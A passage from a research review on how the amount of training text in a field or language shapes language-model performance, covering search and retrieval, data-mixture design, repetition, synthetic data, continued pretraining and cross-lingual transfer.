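*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests the opposite case. Its 335 questions each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, so models have had almost no chance to learn it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software flaws, and the researchers left out widely reported events. None of the 11 models tested reached 2% from memory. With web search, scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4.

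Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the questions. Eight of the 11 models scored higher, so they reached the average searcher's level on facts that almost never appeared in their training text. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the researchers had discarded any question that one of three people could solve within half an hour. The result is still strong evidence that search can make up for missing training text when the answer is on the public web.

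Knowledge from training still helps with search. On BrowseComp, an older test of difficult web searches, the same models scored 14 to 36 points higher than on *LiveBrowseComp*, while the human searchers did about equally well on both. The models can often guess an answer to an older question and use the web to check it. On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document library, more than half of their search queries started from their own ideas rather than from something they had found.

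Document search can make models less accurate when the right documents are missing. In one test, researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer from the library. Six models had solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the depleted library, the average fell to 6.2%. In a field with very few documents online, a fruitless search could similarly cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly from memory.

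*Needle in the Web* (2025) found that most search systems were better at finding pages on Wikipedia and academic sites than on everyday websites. A trade whose knowledge is scattered across forums and suppliers' pages may therefore benefit less from search than an academic subject with the same amount of text.

### Earlier crossing dates

A model that can reason or search may pass a test well before its training exposure alone would predict. If reasoning cut the training text a field needs to a tenth, and training data grew by a factor of 3.7 a year, the formula for crossing dates would put human level about 1.8 years earlier. The tenfold cut is an illustration, since none of these experiments measured the reduction for a whole field.

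If reasoning or retrieval lets two fields reach human level sooner by the same amount, the delay between them stays the same. The delay shrinks only if the field with less text gains more. Reasoning had this effect on Gemini 3 Pro's recall of Wikipedia facts, and retrieval had it in the experiments with GPT-Neo.

Anyone reporting a crossing date should therefore state whether the model could reason and search, and whether the people it was compared with could look things up. Bar candidates, for example, take the exam without reference books, although practicing lawyers have them. If models can search, a field's share of the training text matters less, and the order in which models reach human level in different fields depends more on which fields have their working knowledge online in searchable form. Many fields with little training text will still lag, because what is missing from the training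 data is often missing from the web too.

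## How developers raise the weight of a small domain in training

A field with little text on the web can still make up a large share of a model's training data, because developers choose the mixture. In *Olmo 3*, a selected set of mathematical web pages made up about 0.4% of the collected tokens but 2.6% of the training tokens.

### Filtering out other text

Developers can raise a field's share of the training text by removing other text, without adding any about the field. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them using simple rules to filter out spam, repetitive text, very short pages and languages other than English. If every page about a field had remained, the field's share of the documents would have become about 6.5 times as large.

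Filters can also remove text about the field itself. The same team dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which would exclude many specification sheets and parts lists.

After filtering, the team chose how much weight to give each of 24 web topics. They trained many small models, each on a different mix of topics, and tested them. They used the scores to fit a formula that predicts how well any mix will do, then picked the mix with the best predicted score. This mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does. Models with 1 billion parameters did worse on only 13 of 54 tests when trained on the new mix instead of the natural one.

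The chosen weights depend on the tests. When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or coding alone, the resulting mix favoured that ability. A field that no test covers is unlikely to gain weight this way.

### Repeating a small dataset

Filtering can't supply more text about a field than exists, so developers also repeat what they have. The Olmo 3 team trained on the mathematical pages about 4.5 times on average and allowed at most seven passes over any web text. Walsh and colleagues repeated their mathematics data four times in the largest of OLMo 2's mid-training mixtures.

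After several passes over the same documents, a model starts to overfit. It memorises their accidental details and gets worse at predicting other text from the same field. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, measured when this happens for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. They took a fixed sample from one field, repeated it between one and seven times, and filled the rest of the training run with web pages. They measured the loss on unseen text from that field.

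The loss was lowest after about five passes for mathematics and after fewer for the other three fields. The best number of passes depended mainly on how predictable the text was. It had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss, but only 0.02 with the amount of unique text. Li and colleagues suggest that less predictable text contains more noise, which a model increasingly memorises with each pass. Repetition may therefore help less in medicine than in mathematics, even when text is equally scarce.

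*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the data company DatologyAI, reports benefits from many more passes. The team mixed 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs into a 200-billion-token training run. At a mixing ratio of 5%, the run repeated the small dataset about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned the model on the same data and compared it with a model trained on that data only in fine-tuning. The best models with early exposure had 0.8 to 2.0% lower loss on unseen text from the field. For music, early exposure matched the other model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens.

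These percentages are small, but the gains from a larger model are also small. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. The high number of useful passes doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who measured the loss straight after pretraining and used much larger samples relative to the length of training.

### Showing fewer facts more often

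Repeating a field's text barely helps when the field's share is below the critical mixing ratio. Gu and colleagues tested two remedies, the first of which was discarding some of the field's text.

Their models with 410 million parameters had learned almost none of the 1.28 million invented biographies, even when biographies made up as much as 30% of the training text. The researchers then trained on a random subset of the biographies but still tested the model on all of them. Keeping 25% of the biographies raised accuracy to 23.5%, keeping 50% raised it to 37.5%, and keeping 56.25% raised it to 39.8%. At 62.5%, accuracy fell back to near zero.

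Discarding facts can lift the remaining ones above the minimum frequency at which a model of a given size learns them. Suppose the minimum is one appearance per million tokens, and each of 1,000 facts appears 0.6 times per million. The model learns none of them. If the developer drops half the facts and gives their tokens to the rest, each remaining fact appears 1.2 times per million, and the model can learn all 500. If the developer drops only 100, the other 900 still appear too rarely.

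The second remedy is to restate the facts compactly. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, along with paraphrases, and added short records of each person's name, birth date and occupation. They kept the mixing ratio at 10%. A record uses far fewer tokens than a paragraph, so each fact appeared more often. The model learned four times as many facts when the records added 10% to the dataset's tokens, and 20 times as many when they added 30%. Training on a random half of the biographies, without the records, also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

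Subsets and compact records are both most useful for small models, because larger models can learn facts that appear less often. A model trained on a subset never sees the discarded facts. Compact records avoid this problem, but they suit names and dates better than procedures that need explaining.

### Rewriting and generating text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite documents about a field. This adds tokens without repeating wording, and it can turn a page into an exercise or a dialogue. The Olmo 3 team had another model rewrite mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of new text. A short training run that included this text raised their model's score by 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 27.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The baseline was the same model before the run, so further training on any text might have produced some of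 the gain.

Rewriting web pages doesn't always produce better training text. One team tried five kinds of synthetic text that Nvidia had made from web pages and found only the question-and-answer pairs worth using. The other four, which included summaries and lists of facts, did worse than natural text.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes synthetic text on a much larger scale. Developers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of six open models. To produce programming exercises, they gave a language model one of 1,304 algorithms, a snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, style and subject. The model wrote 259 million exercises this way, then wrote solutions that included its reasoning.

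For general knowledge, the K2-Horizon team started with questions from Quora and Google searches and had a model write deeper follow-up questions. For each of about 6 million questions, they retrieved eight documents and had a model write something based on them, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan. The results totaled 3.18 trillion tokens.

Synthetic text easily becomes repetitive. The language model ended 73% of its programming exercises with "Good luck!", and the developers had to strip the phrase out. They also measured how much the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. An early version of the document-based text was clearly more repetitive than natural web text, and they fixed this by adding search and more varied instructions.

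The method also depends on existing sources. It will produce few questions about a trade that people rarely ask about, and a search for the trade's procedures may find nothing. A language model can restate and combine what the documents contain, but it cannot reliably supply a machine's settings if neither the documents nor its training text describe them.

More synthetic text isn't always better for a large model. The K2-Horizon team compared a mixture weighted towards web pages with one weighted towards instruction-style examples, such as questions with model answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture averaged 40.5% across 13 tests and the web-heavy one 36.6%. From small training runs, the team predicted that the web-heavy mixture would score higher at 31 billion parameters, by 57.4% to 55.1%, so they chose it.

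### Continued pretraining

A developer can leave the main mixture unchanged and train the finished model further on text from one field, which is called continued pretraining. A field that was a tiny part of the original training text can make up most of the text in this stage.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, did this for materials science. They wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on research in areas such as aerospace and semiconductors, most of which ask for the result of a real experiment. They then adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, in three steps:

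1. They continued its pretraining on 10.94 billion tokens, of which 78.5% came from materials papers, 1.5% was synthetic and 20% was general text.
2. They fine-tuned it on 133,000 examples, about 23,000 of them about materials.
3. They had a copy of the model answer problems with the relevant evidence in front of it, and trained the model to give similar answers without the evidence.

The score rose from 36.7% for the official version of the model to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model tested, scored 53.7% (95% confidence interval 48.9 to 58.4%), so the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The materials papers came to about 8.6 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.06% of a 15-trillion-token training run.

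The adapted model also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two other materials tests. It gained almost nothing on a third, based on an Indian graduate entrance examination, where the original model already scored 94.8%. Continued pretraining seems able to help most where ordinary training text has left gaps in the model's knowledge.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the extra text. Chen and colleagues didn't test the three steps separately on the large model. An answer with any wrong option scored zero, and most of the general models often chose every correct option plus a wrong one. The adapted model did this on only 5% of the problems with several correct answers, so part of its gain may have come from learning to choose fewer options. Composite materials are overrepresented in the training papers and the test.

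Training on one field can make a model forget others. In tests on smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 10% general text was too little to prevent this and that 15 to 25% was enough. With 20% general text, the adapted model still lost 2.3 points on MMLU, although its average over six general tests rose slightly.

The benefit also depends on how long the original model has trained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments, including continued pretraining on code and mathematics. The loss on the new field followed

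loss = *E* + *A* × *D*₁^(−*a*) × *D*₂^(−(*b* − *c* log *D*₁)).

*D*₁ is the number of tokens in the original training, *D*₂ is the number in the second stage, and the other letters are positive constants. A model with more original training starts with a lower loss, but its exponent for *D*₂ is smaller, so each further token about the new field helps less. If the exponent fell from 0.10 to 0.05, ten times as much text about the field would reduce the part of the loss above *E* by 11% instead of 21%. Today's models train for a very long time, so it may be better to include a small field's text in the original mixture.

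### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning usually takes far less data than continued pretraining, often thousands of example questions with good answers. It can quickly teach a model the format and habits of a profession. But the model trains only on the small dataset, with no general text to limit overfitting. In the DatologyAI experiments, the loss on unseen text from the field began to rise after about five passes, and the model lost some of its general knowledge. Models whose pretraining had included text from the field needed less adjustment and lost less general knowledge.

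Reinforcement learning can replace some of the missing text. The developer supplies tasks and a program that checks the results, so nobody has to write out solutions. The model attempts each task, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of their largest model this way, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then combined the copies' parameters into a single model, which kept most of the gains.

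This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. A small model can also settle on one way of answering and stop exploring others, as the team's smallest model did when trained on mathematics. They prevented this by alternating between mathematics and coding. Practice also doesn't teach arbitrary facts, which is probably why Ma and Hewitt's training on trivia barely improved recall of the most obscure facts.

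Training that relies on a checker is easier to set up in some fields than in others. A computer can test a program by running it or compare a number with the correct answer, but it can't easily tell whether a nurse has reassured a patient or a surveyor has judged a roof correctly. Training in these fields needs human graders or a realistic simulation.

### The mixtures that open models disclose

Reports on open models from 2025 and 2026 show how much weight developers give to code and mathematics. The table includes the first training phase described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). All figures are percentages of training tokens.

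| Mixture | Web pages, including rewritten ones | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, pretraining | 76.1 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| German and English model, first phase | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| *K2-Horizon*, web-heavy candidate | 36.8 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| *Olmo 3*, mid-training | 27.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

The categories are only roughly comparable because some developers count instruction examples or reasoning about code and mathematics separately. The K2-Horizon models were trained on slightly altered versions of the candidate in the table.

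A field's share can also change greatly between stages of training, which a single figure can obscure. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web pages fall from 70% of the first stage to 26% of the second and about 10% of the last, while code rises from 9% to 19% and then falls to 8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a mid-training mixture of 45% coding, 30% science, technology and mathematics, 15% general knowledge, and 10% text kept from pretraining. Beam's developers turned licensed documents into worked procedures and tasks with checkable answers.

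One company's priorities can spread to other developers' models through the training data it releases. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from collections that Nvidia had released, including separate ones for code, mathematics and law. The German and English model got about half its mixture from Nvidia's web collections, but its developers raised German to 7.2%, whereas Nvidia's reference mixture gave 5% to all languages other than English combined.

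Commercial demand and researchers' interests partly determine how much a model trains on a field, so the field's share of the web only imperfectly predicts when models will master it. The error is likely to be largest for code and mathematics, where developers have raised the share of existing text and generated trillions of new tokens. Web share should be a better guide for fields such as mining and farming, which have few dedicated collections and which models learn about mostly from ordinary web pages.

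## How language skill follows the amount of text in a language

Fields such as law and mining are hard to compare because each needs its own test, but researchers can set the same task in every language. The amount of text also varies far more between languages than between fields. English makes up 41% of the pages in an early 2026 Common Crawl release, German 6.0%, Polish 2.0%, Finnish 0.37%, Icelandic 0.038% and Fijian about 0.0001%. English therefore has roughly 400,000 times as many pages as Fijian.

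### Translating out of English and back

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared these shares with how well 53 models translate into 29 languages. Each model translated English sentences into another language, then translated them back into English in a separate request that did not include the original. Three small language models scored how much of the original meaning remained. A sentence could get full marks with different wording, for example if "raining cats and dogs" came back as "raining heavily".

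The judges read only English, so they were no less reliable for small languages. On a sample of 300 translations, their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists. The table shows results for the harder half of the sentences, averaged over all models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
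| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | about 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across the 29 languages, the average score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94), so share accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. Between Fijian and German, the score rises by an average of about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in share. On the judges' original five-point scale, translations through German usually lost little or none of the meaning, while those through Fijian typically lost a substantial part of it.

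The relationship seems to flatten at both ends. German has more than twice Portuguese's share but scores about the same, and Quechua has about ten times Fijian's share but scores only 0.01 higher. Smith and colleagues' curve for scholarly references has a similar shape.

Burkert and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among the 10 Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the other 19 (0.84). This suggests that the overall correlation doesn't arise just because related languages score alike for reasons unrelated to text.

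The test can't separate a model's skill from the difficulty of the language pair. Some of the meaning lost in Fijian may be hard for anyone to carry over from English. Burkert and colleagues also tested grammar, but they wrote different trick sentences for each language, so those scores can't be compared between languages.

### Why Maltese does so well

Maltese has about half a million speakers and roughly the same share of web pages as Kinyarwanda. The line from Fijian to German predicts a score of about 0.47 for Maltese, but its actual score is 0.74. The line predicts that score for a language with more than a hundred times as many pages.

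Burkert and colleagues suggest that institutional investment and carefully translated text explain the difference. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which publishes laws and other documents in both Maltese and English. These paired documents demonstrate the skill that the test measures, so models might do less well in Maltese on a test of casual conversation.

Another possible reason is that developers give these collections far more weight in training than their share of the web. Maltese also uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed many words from Italian and English, so models may benefit from what they learn in larger languages. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. If the translated documents are the main reason, models could also do much better in a small profession with good manuals and worked examples than its web share suggests.

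### Subject and verb agreement in 101 languages

Translation scores depend on English as well as the other language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) avoids this by using a test of 121,305 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one word ending, as in "Many details remain..." and "Many details remains...". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

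The tested models come from six families and have between 0.6 billion and 35 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family before post-training.

| Text in Common Crawl | Number of languages | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish | 97.9% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% |
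| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 83.2% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic, Nheengatu | 65.3% |

Chen and Jumelet also fitted a regression to each family's results:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(corpus size) + *c* × (size rank).

The size rank is 0 for the smallest model in the family, 1 for the next, and so on. The coefficient *b* was between 0.054 and 0.062, so ten times as much text was associated with an extra 5.4 to 6.2 percentage points of accuracy. The regressions accounted for 54 to 65% of the variation. They appear to cover 89 of the 101 languages, probably because the others had no text in the corpus and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

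The paper doesn't report *c*, but its average scores give some idea of the effect of model size. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 77.3% at 1 billion parameters to 84.2% at 27 billion. According to the regression, about 13 times as much text would produce a similar gain.

Guessing scores 50%, so six points is 12% of the range between guessing and a perfect score. The rough line for translation also rises by 12% of its scale per tenfold increase in share. The match could be a coincidence, because the tests are so different. In both cases, a single slope leaves out a good deal of variation. Average accuracy rises by 18 points from the lowest band in the table to the next, then by 11, and then by 4 as scores approach 100%.

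Some languages are far from the trend. Gemma 3's largest model scored 97% in Middle French and 84.5% in Wolof, though both are in the lowest band. The Middle French score is probably high because the language resembles modern French, but the Wolof score is harder to explain. The model scored 11% in Tupinambá and 17% in Warlpiri, far worse than guessing, but the test has only 9 pairs in Tupinambá and 12 in Warlpiri.

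These tiny test sets make the lowest band look somewhat worse than it is. When Chen and Jumelet kept only the band's 12 languages with the most pairs, the same model's average rose from 66.7% to 72.0%, still well below its 86.6% in the next band. Its score of 59% in Gothic is much stronger evidence of a real weakness because it is based on 1,579 pairs.

The trend held even for TinyAya, a small model from Cohere Labs that covers more than 70 languages and deliberately emphasises those with little text. Its coefficient of 0.062 was the highest of all.

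Post-training, which mostly uses text in large languages, can widen the gap. It lowered average accuracy in all six families. Among pairs that a model had originally got right by the same margin, the odds of getting them wrong after post-training were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest band as in the highest.

Similar correlations appear in other kinds of tests. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The rank correlation between their performance in a language and the size of that language's web corpus was 0.77 on one dataset and 0.73 on another.

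*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts about languages, such as whether a language uses one word for both "hand" and "arm". In a well-documented sample of 100 languages, GPT-4o's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how well resourced each language was digitally. Across all 2,660 languages, the correlation was only 0.23. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the source database has only a few facts about many languages, and most of the 2,660 share the lowest category of digital resources. A model can also learn such facts from English descriptions without reading any text in the language.

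### Large languages out of order

Among languages with plenty of text, skill follows the amount of text much less regularly. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested three older models in 12 languages. Each of the 40 test items was a short situation followed by a yes-or-no question. In one, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the languages, with Burkert and colleagues' web shares for comparison.

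| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| German | 6.0% | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |

Italian was also among the best languages, at 89 to 93%, while Greek was the second worst, at 63 to 72%. GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English. Native speakers scored significantly higher than the models, except for GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. By this standard, GPT-4o had reached human level in Spanish but not in English, which has almost nine times as many web pages.

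Moskvina and colleagues also found that, among languages with non-Latin scripts, models did much better in the larger ones. Among languages that use the Latin alphabet, size made little difference to GPT-4o and Grok-3, and DeepSeek-V3 did worse in the larger ones. The researchers conclude that models need much more training text for non-Latin scripts.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak because they measured a language's size by its number of speakers and tested only five languages with non-Latin scripts. Japanese has about nine times as many web pages as Arabic but only a third as many speakers. The models did worse in Japanese, so measuring size by the amount of text would probably have weakened the pattern.

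In mathematics, too, models can score higher in a language with less text. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) gave models the same school problems in 11 languages. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 96% in English, 89% in Thai, 84% in Swahili, 80% in French and 76% in Japanese. Thai has about a fifteenth as many web pages as Japanese. A model that has learned arithmetic from other languages may need only enough Thai to understand the question.

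Knowledge of a culture seems to depend more on text in its language. Takase and Honda found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, though with considerable scatter (R² = 0.57).

Moskvina and colleagues' results are compatible with a strong effect of share over the full range of languages. Ten of their 12 languages are also in the agreement test, and all ten have more than a billion tokens. At that level, a hundredfold increase in text adds only a few points, so the choice of sentences or a peculiarity of one language can easily reverse the languages' order. The amount of web text on broad subjects differs by less than a factor of ten, so the order in which models reach human level in those subjects may have little to do with the amount of text.

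### Tokenization, script and text quality

Languages with little text also tend to have other disadvantages, which can make their share of training text look more important than it is. One comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into units called tokens. Developers build it from a sample of text, and strings of letters that are common in the sample get their own tokens, so words in less common languages are split into many short fragments.

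Burkert and colleagues measured this for several developers' tokenizers. European languages close to English needed about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean needed 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. With Mistral's and Nvidia's tokenizers, Khmer and Tigrinya needed 10 to 13 times as many, but with Google's, Khmer needed only 2.2 times as many and Tigrinya 3.4. (Token counts per character exaggerate the problem for Chinese, because one Chinese character conveys more than one letter.)

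If one language needs ten times as many tokens as another for the same content, a billion tokens of it contain a tenth as much content. The model also has to learn how these smaller word fragments form words. Part of the apparent effect of a language's share of training text could therefore come from tokenization, which a developer can improve without finding more text.

How much this matters is unclear. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compares models with 14 different tokenizers. The models scored between 27 and 38% on a Persian reading test, where guessing would score 25%. Because these scores are so close to guessing, the test might miss effects that would be important in stronger models.

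Fijian, Quechua and Guarani all use the Latin alphabet, so script can't explain their low translation scores. Models can also learn grammar in an unfamiliar script when there is enough text. The largest Gemma 3 model got 99.8% of the Greek agreement pairs and 99.1% of the Hindi ones right, although Greek did badly in Moskvina and colleagues' test.

A language's script also affects how accurately its share is measured. The program that labels Common Crawl pages by language probably misses many pages in non-Latin scripts. Languages such as Khmer and Tigrinya may therefore have more text than recorded, which would make their scores less impressive.

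Web shares only approximate the shares in models' training text. Takase and Honda had open models generate 100,000 random texts each and estimated the training mixtures from the languages of those texts. The estimated mixtures contained far more English than Common Crawl does. The extra English alone wouldn't change the correlation for the 29 translation languages, which exclude English. If it displaced the same fraction of every other language, the logarithms of their shares would all fall by the same amount. The correlation would change only if developers had also altered the balance among the other languages, as they may have done for Maltese.

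Text quality may matter more than quantity in some cases. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes models trained on text that another model had translated into English from various languages. Models trained on better translations predicted ordinary English better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.86 in magnitude. The size of the original corpus had a weaker effect that was often not statistically significant.

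If small languages have a larger proportion of badly translated web pages, some of the harm that seems to come from too little text actually comes from poor-quality text. Chen and Jumelet suggest training models from scratch on different mixtures, which could separate the two effects by varying the amount of text while keeping its quality the same.

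## How training in one language improves another

A model that answers a question in Swahili may have learned the answer from English. Facts, methods of reasoning and some words carry over between languages, so training on one language can raise a model's scores in another. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Because of it, a language's share of the training text leaves out some of the text that helps a model learn that language. Cross-lingual transfer also includes losses, which occur when two languages compete for the same parameters.

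### Counting text in other languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their text came from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. They fitted a formula for the loss on unseen text in one language, the target:

loss = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−α) + *B* × *F*^(−β).

*N* is the number of parameters, *F* is the effective amount of text, and the other letters are constants that depend on the language. *F* also counts text in other languages:

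*F* = *S*(target) + τ₁ × *S*(language 1) + τ₂ × *S*(language 2) + τ₃ × *S*(language 3) + τ₄ × *S*(all others).

Each weight τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token from another language is worth. Three languages have their own weights and the rest share one. Longpre and colleagues considered giving separate weights to the languages they expected to help most, but got better predictions by giving them to the three that appeared most often alongside the target in their mixtures.

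*S* discounts repeated text. Suppose that a model trains on *D* tokens of a language that has only *U* distinct tokens. *S* equals *D* during the first pass through the text. After that,

*S* = *U* × [1 + (1 − *e*^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ],

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

MADLAD-400 has about 770 million tokens of Swahili. In the example below, a model trains on them four times, along with much more text in other languages. The weights and the λ of 0.5 are invented for illustration.

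| Text | Tokens trained on | After the discount for repeats | Weight | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3.08 billion | 1.97 billion | 1 | 1.97 billion |
| English | 40 billion | 40 billion | 0.05 | 2.00 billion |
| All others | 50 billion | 50 billion | 0.01 | 0.50 billion |
| Total | | | | 4.47 billion |

More than half of the effective text comes from other languages. Longpre and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 for models trained only on Swahili. With that β, increasing the effective text from 1.97 to 4.47 billion tokens lowers the data term, *B* × *F*^(−β), by 19%. A language with 40 billion tokens of its own would gain much less, because another 2.5 billion would add only 6% to its effective text.

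Transfer also lets a model keep improving in a language with little text after that text runs out. In this example, more passes over the Swahili text could never raise its contribution above 2.31 billion tokens, but a developer could still add English, which has 2.8 trillion tokens in MADLAD-400. The formula probably exaggerates this benefit. It implies that enough English could replace Swahili altogether, but English text contains very few Swahili words.

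In multilingual runs, the formula accounted for 70% of the variation in loss when it counted only target-language text, and 98% when it also counted text in other languages. For mixtures left out of the fitting, it accounted for 64% with target-language text alone, 66% with all other languages grouped together, and 82% with the languages weighted separately. The choice of other languages therefore matters, as well as the amount of text they add.

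### Which languages help each other

To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They trained another on equal amounts of the target and a second language, the source, until it reached the same loss. If the first model used *M* tokens and the second used *T*, the transfer score is

score = (2 × *M* − *T*) / *M*.

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the source text neither helped nor hurt. The score would be 0.5 if the model needed only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion.

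The researchers measured about 80 scores directly, all among ten major languages, and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments that took less compute. In models with 2 billion parameters, English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. For less similar languages, the benefit in one direction poorly predicted the benefit in the other.

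A shared script helped more than a shared language family. Language pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Languages that share a script can share tokens, so what a model learns about a word or part of a word in one language may be useful in the other.

Shared vocabulary can also help languages from different families. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mixtures that were half Chinese. The other half was almost all Spanish for one model and almost all Japanese for the other. The model with more Japanese had a clearly lower loss on Chinese, probably because written Japanese and Chinese share many words.

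Both of Longpre and colleagues' averages are negative, so adding a second language usually slowed the learning of the first, but the slowdown was modest and the model learned the second language as well. At a score of −0.23, the bilingual model needs about 12% more target-language text than the single-language model. At −0.39, it needs about 20% more.

English may still help Swahili despite these negative scores. By the time a model has trained on 42 billion tokens in the target language, text in another language probably helps it little, but the two languages still compete for parameters. Scores were higher when models had trained on less text. The benefit for a language with under a billion tokens could be much larger than these averages suggest.

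### Why interference shrinks as models grow

Languages interfere with each other because they share a limited number of parameters. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect by training models on equal amounts of text in up to 50 languages. They fitted the formula

loss = *L* + *A* × *K*^0.11 × *N*^(−α) + *B* × *K*^(−0.04) × *D*^(−β),

where *K* is the number of languages, *D* is the number of tokens in each, and *L* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the second term, which reflects limited capacity, by 16%. It lowers the third, which reflects limited text, by 5%, because the languages help each other. As a model grows, the capacity term shrinks, and the 16% penalty shrinks with it.

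By this formula, covering four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

Transfer scores also improved with model size. For pairs that interfered in small models, such as English and Chinese, the scores moved closer to zero in larger models. Interference may be much weaker in today's leading models, but the study only tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

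Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no interference with English in models of 3 billion parameters. English always supplied 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. The loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave the smaller languages a more equal share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. The two studies' results probably differ because most of the 400 languages had very little text, whereas Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same amount.

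Foroutan and colleagues also found that English harms other languages mainly by replacing their text. Adding English to a fixed 90 billion tokens of other languages had little effect on those languages, even when English reached 60% of the mixture. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages began to rise once English passed about 40%.

### The narrowing gap on translated exams

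If much of a model's knowledge transfers between languages, its exam scores should differ less than the amounts of training text in each language do. OpenAI tested this in 2023 by machine-translating the MMLU questions. In 24 of 26 languages, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models, including GPT-3.5 (70.0%), had scored in English.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) lists some of GPT-4's scores on a test that was machine-translated into other languages: 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. Even the Welsh score was less than one model generation behind the English score on this test. Some of the gap may have come from translation mistakes.

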